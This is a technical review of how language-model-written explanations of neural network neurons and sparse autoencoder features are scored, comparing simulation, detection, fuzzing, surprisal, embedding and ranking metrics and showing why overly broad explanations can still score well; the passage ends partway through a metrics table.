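# Evaluating whether automated explanations of neural network features identify a single feature or a cluster

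## What would it mean for an explanation to name a single feature?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to, in short phrases such as "legal clauses", "plural nouns" or "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such explanations for individual neurons, and OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. Much of the work since concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's internal activity in terms of a large learned dictionary.

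A feature is a scalar computed inside a network, either the activation of one neuron or that of one SAE unit. It fires on a token or text when that activation is above zero or a stated threshold. An explanation names a single feature if a reader who has only the explanation could predict when the feature fires and tell it apart from every other feature. Many explanations allow acceptable predictions but don't make clear which of several features they describe. Others describe only part of what their feature responds to.

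### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer includes a feed-forward network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of that network's intermediate dimensions and counts it as firing when its activation is positive.

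Many neurons respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this account, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards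 a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle that when there are more concepts than neurons, not every concept can have its own neuron, and neurons end up responding to several.

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A network can filter out small false readings like these if few concepts are present at once, which is more likely when concepts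 are sparse.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive concepts A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training a language model to avoid superposition would not stop its neurons from mixing concepts.

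### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE leaves the network as it is and looks for better units in its activations. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes an activation for each feature *i* in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so that a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

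$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ, the decoder direction of feature *i*, is what that feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on total feature activation that pushes most features to zero on any given token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest activations.

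In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token. For 82% of a random sample of features, the best-matching neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. The features were also generally easier to describe than neurons.

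Still, the training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and includes no measure of meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. An SAE feature may represent one concept or several, so this has to be checked.

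### From activating texts to a tested explanation

Millions of features are too many to check by hand, so language models do it. Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and collect passages on which the feature fires. One model, the explainer, reads these passages and summarises what they have in common. In an example from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the explainer should answer "mathematics"; if it fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the explainer should answer "misspellings". Another model, the judge, reads the explanation and predicts where the feature fires in some new passages. The score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

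In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an explainer model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from up to ten of the strongest activating passages and five from each quarter of the range of activation. The judge, a model from a different developer, received up to 50 passages on which the feature fired and 50 random ones on which it did not, all from articles not shown to the explainer. In a harder version of the test, the passages on which the feature did not fire came from places where a feature with a similar decoder direction did.

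Kim and colleagues point out two weaknesses of any such evaluation. No feature comes with a correct explanation to compare against, so language models are checking explanations written by language models. Also, a low score can mean either that the explainer missed the pattern or that the feature has no clean pattern.

### Precision and recall of an explanation

We can compare the texts an explanation covers with the texts on which the feature fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, formalized this comparison by treating an explanation as a set of strings and testing whether the neuron fires on all of them and on nothing else.

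Gao and colleagues describe a standard example in which a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" is explained as "the word *stop*". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop" occurs in 100 of 10,000 sampled texts, and the feature fires on 20 of those 100 and nowhere else.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers the text | 20 | 80 |
| Explanation does not cover the text | 0 | 9,900 |

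The precision of the explanation is the share of covered texts on which the feature fires, here 20 out of 100, or 0.2. Its recall is the share of firing texts that it covers, here 20 out of 20, or 1.0. If 12 of the 20 firing texts contain the phrase *don't stop*, changing the explanation to "the phrase *don't stop*" raises precision to 1.0 and lowers recall to 12 out of 20, or 0.6. Making an explanation too wide lowers its precision, and making it too narrow lowers its recall.

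Papers use different terms for precision and recall, which causes some confusion. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is usually present when the feature fires, which corresponds to the explanation's recall. They use "sensitivity" to mean that the feature usually fires when the concept is present, which corresponds to the explanation's precision. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The recall of "Arabic script" is thus 0.81 over all firing tokens, but it ranges from 0.25 where the feature is barely active to 0.98 where it is strongly active, so a recall figure means little unless the firing threshold is also given.

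Early explanations did poorly on both measures. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the best-scoring GPT-4 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

### Three ways to end up with a cluster

When someone complains that an explanation describes a cluster and not a single feature, they may have any of three situations in mind.

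The explanation may be broader than the feature. "The word *stop*" is an example, and a more precise explanation would fix it. This problem can be detected by collecting texts that the explanation covers and checking whether the feature fails to fire on some of them. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The feature did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "misspellings" was too broad an explanation. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so "misspellings in code" was too narrow, and they settled on errors in code. However, when a feature does not fire on a covered text, the explainer is not always at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that many interpretable features fail to fire on new texts that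 closely resemble their activating examples. In those cases, a narrower explanation that fits the feature may not exist.

A feature may itself mix several concepts, as the neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean does. "Korean text" might have high precision as an explanation of this neuron, if the neuron fires on nearly all Korean, but its recall would be poor. Listing all four concepts would fix the recall, and the explanation would then correctly describe a mixture. Detecting such a mixture requires sampling texts from the feature's whole activation range, since the strongest examples may all come from one concept, and checking whether they fall into unrelated groups. Texts chosen because they match "Korean text" would not reveal that the neuron also fires on HTTP requests.

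An explanation can be accurate and still fit several features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found the annotation "plural nouns" on 101 of 722 features that human experts had labelled. Precision and recall do little to reveal this problem, because each is computed for one feature at a time. For example, if 100 texts contain plural nouns, and one feature fires only on texts 1 to 90 and another only on texts 11 to 100, "plural nouns" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.0 for both. The features disagree on 20 texts, but the explanation gives the same prediction for both features on each of them. A direct comparison would expose the problem. A judge would see one text on which only the first feature fires and one on which only the second does, and would decide which text fits the explanation better.

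These situations overlap in practice. In the example just given, the explanation is also slightly too broad for each feature, so a more specific one might separate them. If an explanation had precision and recall of exactly 1 for two features, the features would fire on the same texts and could differ only in how strongly they fire, where in the network they sit, or what effect they have. No description of the activating texts alone could then tell them apart. Some of McCann's 101 features probably come close to this case, since they come from two models and 18 layers.

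### What depends on the difference

Researchers explain features partly in order to change them. To edit one SAE feature, they replace its activation *f* with a new value *f′* and adjust the network's activation vector accordingly:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f' - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

This formula inserts the decoder direction **d** into the network and does not include the explanation. Two features that share an explanation can have quite different directions. Edits can strongly affect the model's output. When Templeton and colleagues held the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model made up an error message for code that had no bug.

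Each of the three situations leads to a different error. Someone who sets the mixed neuron to zero to suppress Korean would probably also disturb the handling of citations and HTTP requests. Someone who uses the "don't stop" feature to detect the word "stop" will miss most occurrences. Someone who switches off one of several plural-noun features may see no change, because the others carry the same information, and may wrongly conclude that the model does not use plurals. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn about this last error more generally, noting that removing a feature the network uses may have no visible effect if the network has redundant pathways.

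The same applies to claims about mechanism. A paper may report that a model uses "a plural-noun feature" to choose the form of a verb. McCann argues that readers should take this to mean one of the features with that label, of which there are 101 in his data. Even an explanation that identifies the right unit describes only what makes it fire. Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons play the role their explanations suggest. They copied a neuron's activation from one input into the model's run on another and checked whether the output changed to match. For a neuron explained by "years", the prompt would be "The year after 2023 is", with the neuron's activation taken from a prompt about a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons in their sample carried the explained concepts to the output.

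## How are automated explanations scored?

Most scores compare a judge's predictions with a feature's real activations. They differ in which texts the judge gets and in whether it predicts a number for every token or gives one answer per text.

We can compare them using an invented feature that fires on the names of musical instruments and, more weakly, on the verb "played" in sentences about music. The explainer's output is "names of musical instruments", which leaves out the verb. The activations and judge's answers given for this feature below are also invented.

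### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 for its explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, lay out the steps. GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 texts, and for each neuron GPT-4 read the 20 texts with the strongest activations and wrote an explanation. The judge, which OpenAI calls the simulator, was also GPT-4. It read the explanation and an evaluation text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 stands for the neuron's maximum. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated activations *s* over all tokens *t*:

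$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of evaluation texts may contain almost no firing to predict. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no simple explanation covers everything they respond to. OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, calculated on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most.

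Suppose the evaluation set for the instrument feature has one top-activating text, "She played the violin", and one random text, "Trains leave every hour".

| Token | She | played | the | violin | Trains | leave | every | hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.88, although the simulator missed one of the two tokens that activate the feature. If "played" activated the feature as strongly as "violin", the same miss would lower the score to 0.65. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted 5 for "violin" would still score 0.88.

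The negatives in simulation are the individual tokens on which the feature does not activate, in both the top-activating texts and the random ones. The calculation does not use any other feature's activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) calls this mix of texts standard in the literature, but also says that researchers traditionally run simulation on activating texts only. In that case, the only negatives are the inactive tokens around the active ones.

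OpenAI used correlation as a cheap substitute for another test, ablation scoring. In ablation scoring, the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones inside the network, and the score depends on how much the network's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here *m*(*x*) stands for the network's next-token probabilities on text *x*, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over tokens. The denominator uses a constant, the neuron's mean activation *μ*. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means that they work no better than the constant. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found that correlation is a reasonable proxy for this score.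 OpenAI also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, since an explanation could in principle help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that no human would understand.

Most neurons scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 reached 0.8. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. OpenAI then searched that layer for directions that were easier to explain, alternately explaining a direction and adjusting it to raise its score, and the average rose to 0.718. This suggests that neurons were often the wrong units to explain, although the search directly optimised the score that OpenAI reported. OpenAI could also raise scores by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and using them to revise the explanation, but GPT-4's explanations remained worse than human ones.

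### Detection

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of an SAE feature should mainly predict whether the feature fires, rather than how strongly. An SAE feature doesn't fire on nearly any token, so a predictor could capture most of the variation by outputting zero where it expects the feature not to fire and the feature's average positive activation elsewhere. On this view, an explanation is a yes-or-no classifier, and its score should measure how well it separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not.

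Paulo and colleagues tested several ways of scoring explanations on SAEs for two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs had about 16,000 or 131,000 features. The paper reports 262,000 features for the Llama SAEs in its results but 65,000 in an appendix. The researchers recorded activations over 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 corpus and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens for each feature. Most of their comparisons used a little over 500 features. They scored each explanation on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each decile of its activations, and 100 where it did not. Features that never fired in the 10 million tokens could not be scored this way. In the larger Gemma SAE, these made up an average of 15% of the features in a layer.

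In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five shuffled passages at a time, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each passage. Nothing in the passages indicates where the feature fires. The score is the judge's accuracy. EleutherAI, the research group to which three of the four authors belong, described an earlier version in July 2024 that used 50 firing passages and 20 random silent ones. Because the two sets differed in size, EleutherAI computed balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on the firing passages and on the silent ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

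The example for the instrument feature uses the same proportions with fewer passages, five where the feature fires and two where it doesn't. The table also includes the judge's answers in fuzzing, the score described next.

| Passage | Feature fires on | Detection: does it fire here? | Fuzzing: are these marks right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She played the violin | played, violin | yes | no |
| A cello stood in the corner | cello | yes | yes |
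| He tuned his guitar | guitar | yes | yes |
| The flute solo was too long | flute | yes | yes |
| They played until midnight | played | no | no |

In detection, the judge correctly identifies four of the five passages on which the feature fires. It also correctly answers that the feature does not fire on "Trains leave every hour" and "The price of wheat fell". Balanced accuracy is the average of 4/5 and 2/2, or 0.9. The overlooked verb in "She played the violin" does not lower the score, because the judge does not have to find the tokens that made the feature fire.

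The negative examples in detection are random passages on which the feature does not activate, and the score does not depend on any other feature. The *Massive Activations* test from the previous section is also a form of detection.

The solved examples in a judge's prompt may affect how literally it takes an explanation. Paulo and colleagues used an example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the solution, a passage about a tackle and a guard is marked as matching, but one about a defensive end is not. All three are football positions and none is a tight end, so a strict reading would reject both passages and a loose reading would accept both. A judge that learns from this example may give little weight to the words that make an explanation specific.

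### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks in each passage are right. Under its prompt, it should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation.

EleutherAI made both the correctly and the incorrectly marked passages from texts on which the feature fires. It took seven passages from each decile of activation. In five of them, it marked the tokens on which the feature fired. In the other two, it marked randomly chosen tokens on which the feature did not fire, matching the average number of marks per passage. This gave 50 correctly marked passages and 20 incorrectly marked ones.

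The instrument explanation does worse here than in detection. The judge rejects the correct marks on "played" and "violin" in "She played the violin" because "played" is not an instrument. It rejects "They played until midnight" for the same reason, so it accepts only three of the five correct markings. If it also rejects two incorrect markings, "corner" in the cello passage and "his" in the guitar passage, its balanced accuracy is the average of 3/5 and 2/2, or 0.8.

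In EleutherAI's version, the negatives are activating texts with the wrong words marked, so the judge has to use the explanation to identify the right words within a text on the right topic. Paulo and colleagues may have set an easier task. They describe 100 activating and 100 *non-activating* passages per feature, and they suggest that, for a web address feature, the wrong marks usually fell on text that was not a web address. A judge could reject such a passage by its topic alone. Neither version involves any other feature.

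Judges sometimes miss wrong marks. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing largely agreed on activating passages, but its judge did badly on passages with wrong marks, even though the marks were random. It suspected the task was too hard for the model, which was Llama 3 70B in most experiments.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal scoring does not require the judge to answer questions. The judge is a base model, one trained only to continue text, and it computes how probable each passage **x** is after the explanation **z** and after a fixed substitute **z̃**, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the information value of the explanation for that passage:

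$$\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{z}})$$

The explanation "Names of musical instruments" should make a sentence about a violin more probable and barely change the probability of one about trains. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen firing passage has a higher information value than a randomly chosen silent one. Suppose the explanation adds 2 to the log-probability of each of the four firing passages that mention an instrument and 0.1 to the fifth, "They played until midnight", while the two silent passages gain 0 and 0.3. The firing passage has the higher value in nine of the ten possible pairs of a firing and a silent passage, so the score is 0.9.

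Feldhus and Kopf group surprisal scoring with methods that test a feature's causal effect on the model's output. This seems mistaken, because surprisal scoring uses probabilities from the judge model (Llama 3.1 70B in this case) and doesn't intervene on the network that contains the feature.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small encoder with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and their cosine similarity measures how well the passage matches the explanation. The score is again an AUROC. An encoder with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better scores. Both surprisal and embedding scoring use passages that do not activate the feature as negatives, and neither calculation involves other features.

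Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, which concerns a feature's effect on the output rather than the texts on which it fires. EleutherAI tried generation scoring, where a model writes ten texts to fit the explanation and the score is the number on which the feature fires. This method uses no negative examples. For a significant fraction of explanations, the model's texts did not activate the feature, but EleutherAI could not tell whether the explanations lacked necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

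### Which activating texts enter the score

Scores depend on the choice of positive examples as well as negative ones. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only a feature's strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explainer given passages from the whole range of activations also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy. The first explanation had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the second 0.93, because the scoring passages came from all ten deciles of activation. If they had come only from the top, the narrow explanation would have scored well.

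Showing the explainer passages from the whole range can also produce a worse explanation. For another feature, passages from the top of the range led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 in detection. Passages from the whole range led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises evaluations that use only the inputs with the strongest activations, because they measure recall but not precision. It recommends correlating activations with the presence of the concept. Simulation also uses a correlation, but it has much the same limitation when researchers run it only on top-activating texts.

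### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of features from four layers of the larger Gemma SAE in five ways. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
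| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, and they rank explanations similarly. Embedding and surprisal scoring work with whole passages, and they agree with each other but very little with simulation. Some of the disagreement may be due to a weak simulator. On a smaller set of 100 features, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 70B raised simulation's correlation with each of the other scores by 0.06 to 0.08.

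Individual features show why the scores differ. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but the explanation was too vague about context for it to pick out the right passages. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of an address activated the feature. A third, about words that indicate movement or connect clauses, scored 0.74 with embeddings because most of the activating sentences mentioned movement, but 0.04 in simulation because the judge chose the wrong words. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible. If fuzzing is high and detection is low, for instance, the explanation probably describes the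 right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature.

They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59, while surprisal and embedding scoring reached only 0.34 and 0.32. This is decent support for fuzzing, but the raters judged how well an explanation fits a given passage, not whether it also fits many passages on which the feature is inactive.

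*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* places many existing metrics in one mathematical framework and applies two simple sanity checks to them. Many common metrics failed because their scores did not change after massive changes to the concept labels.

The same number means different things under different scoring methods. For explanations by Llama 70B, the median score was 0.76 in fuzzing, 0.74 in detection and 0.29 in simulation. Random explanations scored 0.51, 0.51 and −0.02, so a detection score of 0.74 is only about halfway from chance to perfect. SAEs with random weights scored 0.55 in fuzzing. Scores also depend on the judge. When Llama 8B judged the same explanations, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, so fuzzing scores are comparable only if they come from similar judges.

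### Cost

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B. Detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676, and embedding scoring about $50. Simulation would cost about $3,600 if the judge predicts all the activations in a passage at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one token at a time.

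The faster kind of simulation requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which the providers of the best closed models do not make available. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, researchers would have to run the simulation one token at a time, which would cost an estimated $219,100, compared with $5,500 for detection. Prices will have changed since then, but the ratios depend largely on the number of tokens involved. Cheaper scoring also has a statistical advantage, because the same budget covers more passages per feature, including weakly activating ones.

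### Scoring how strongly a feature fires

Detection and fuzzing do not measure how well an explanation predicts the strength of an activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a score that does, called DAME. The judge gets the explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activations, and ranks the texts by predicted activation strength. The score is the share of trials in which the whole order is correct, which would be one in six by random guessing. Across more than 600 SAEs, average accuracy was between 60% and 65%.

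For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared a correct explanation with one that was right about when the feature fires but swapped its high and middle activations. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80 features. Scores based on predicting activations in fixed bins, as in simulation, did so for 67. Yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22, because both explanations make the same yes-or-no predictions. Zhang and Wang point out that with fixed bins, a single extreme activation can stretch the scale so much that quite different activations fall into the same bin.

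Their other objection to yes-or-no scores is less convincing, because it assumes a random sample of texts, and Paulo and colleagues include 100 passages where each feature fires. In a random sample, a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens may not fire at all, and any explanation would then get a perfect score if the judge always predicted that the feature doesn't fire.

DAME uses texts with low activation as negatives instead of having a separate class for them. It considers other features only when choosing which features to test. Zhang and Wang group features by dominance, the average share of the SAE's total activation that a feature contributes, and sample from each group, but dominance does not affect any individual feature's score.

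### Scores in current use

Simulation was still the most common scoring method in Feldhus and Kopf's November 2025 survey, which lists eleven studies that used it and only the work of Paulo and colleagues under detection and fuzzing. One of the eleven, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

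Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts many explanations. One of its explanation types, described on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, adapts OpenAI's 2023 method. The type's name indicates how a model wrote the explanation, not how well the explanation scored. Neuronpedia also received the explanations that Paulo and colleagues produced for their Gemma and Llama SAEs.

Paulo and colleagues released their code as a library called Delphi. Scores from different Delphi users may not be comparable, because users choose their own texts. The forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* used Delphi in an experiment on labels for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. Its activating test passages were the 6th to the 15th strongest for each feature, so a good result would apply only to the top of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues instead sampled all ten deciles.

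SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, evaluates whole SAEs. Zhang and Wang describe it as eight metrics in four categories: reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and feature disentanglement. An SAE can do well in the categories other than interpretability without having features that are easy to explain, so a good overall result is not evidence that any particular explanation is accurate.

In all the standard scores, from simulation to embedding, the judge works with one feature at a time. Paulo and colleagues suggest using features with similar decoder directions to find harder negatives, but their reported scores use random negatives.

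## Why can an explanation that is too broad score well?

Random texts are usually easy to tell apart from texts on which a feature fires. An explanation can cover ten times as many texts as it should and still match hardly any random texts, so a judge using it makes few mistakes.

The best-known case is the "don't stop" neuron, for which the overly broad explanation "the word *stop*" still gets a high score. For its 2023 project, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with discovering this neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues used the example to warn of an illusion of interpretability in SAEs.

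Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 tokens, divided into 31,250 texts of 32 tokens. The word "stop" occurs once in each of 1,000 texts, and a feature fires on 100 of those uses and nowhere else. The explanation "the word *stop*" then has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1.

Suppose a detection test uses 50 of the firing texts and 50 random silent ones, and the judge answers yes whenever a text contains "stop". The judge gets all 50 firing texts right. Of the 31,150 silent texts, 900 (2.9%) contain "stop", so the 50 random ones include one or two on average, and accuracy is about 99%. In 23% of such samples, none of the silent texts contains "stop", and the explanation gets the same perfect score as "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*".

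If all 50 silent texts contained "stop", the judge would answer yes for all 100 texts and be right about 50. Accuracy would drop to 50%, the same as guessing, even though the feature and the explanation hadn't changed. Silent texts of this kind are near-misses, which researchers find by looking for texts that resemble the ones that make the feature fire.

The problem is worse for rarer features. If a word occurs 100 times in the corpus and the feature fires on 10 of those uses, an explanation that names only the word still has a precision of 0.1. But a random sample of 50 texts on which the feature doesn't fire has an 87% chance of not containing the word. Gao and colleagues also warn that this failure gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific.

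### Base rates

Detection measures recall, *R*, and the share of silent texts that the explanation covers, *F*. Precision also depends on the base rate *π*, the share of all texts on which the feature fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

For "the word *stop*", *R* is 1, *F* is 0.029 and *π* is 0.0032, so precision is 0.1. Balanced accuracy is (*R* + 1 − *F*)/2, which does not depend on the base rate *π*.

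To reach a precision of 0.9 for this feature, an explanation with perfect recall could cover only about one in 2,800 of the texts where the feature is silent. The explanation "the word *stop*" covers one in 35. Balanced accuracy would be 99.98% for the precise explanation and 98.6% for the broad one, a difference that a few mistakes by the judge could easily hide.

### Activation vectors and concept vectors

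*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), gives a general framework for finding which metrics have this weakness. For one feature and a set of texts or images, the activation vector **a** lists the feature's activation on each input. The concept vector **c** lists how strongly the explanation's concept is present in each input, from 0 to 1. The concept values can come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a judge model. Every metric in the framework is a function of these two vectors.

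Some metrics need yes-or-no values. For these, Oikarinen and colleagues set a fixed top fraction of the activations to 1 and the rest to 0, and round each concept value to 0 or 1. If **â** and **ĉ** are the resulting vectors, then **â** · **ĉ** counts the inputs on which the feature fires and the concept is present. The sums ‖**â**‖₁ and ‖**ĉ**‖₁ count the firing inputs and the covered inputs. The formulas are:

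$$\text{recall} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf c}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf a}\rVert_1} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf c}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf c}\rVert_1}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf c}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf a}\rVert_1+\lVert\hat{\mathbf c}\rVert_1-\hat{\mathbf a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf c}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. It takes all the inputs that are firing, covered or both, and gives the share that are both.

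Some researchers treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall. A 2015 study of image models therefore used "precision" for what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall.

Their example is a neuron in an image model that fires only on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

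| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is perfect for "pet", the right explanation, but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision is perfect for "pet" as well as for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other three, so it is the only one of these metrics that can identify the right explanation by itself.

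### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start with a concept vector that is correct for a neuron and then damage it. In the missing labels test, each positive label has a 50% chance of becoming 0, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, randomly chosen inputs become positive until the concept covers about twice as many inputs as before, which simulates an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged vector a lower score than the original in both tests.

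A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. One version used real units from vision and language models in eight settings. Another used simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly and fired on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

The table gives the share of real units for which the score dropped, for twelve of the 18 metrics.

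| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
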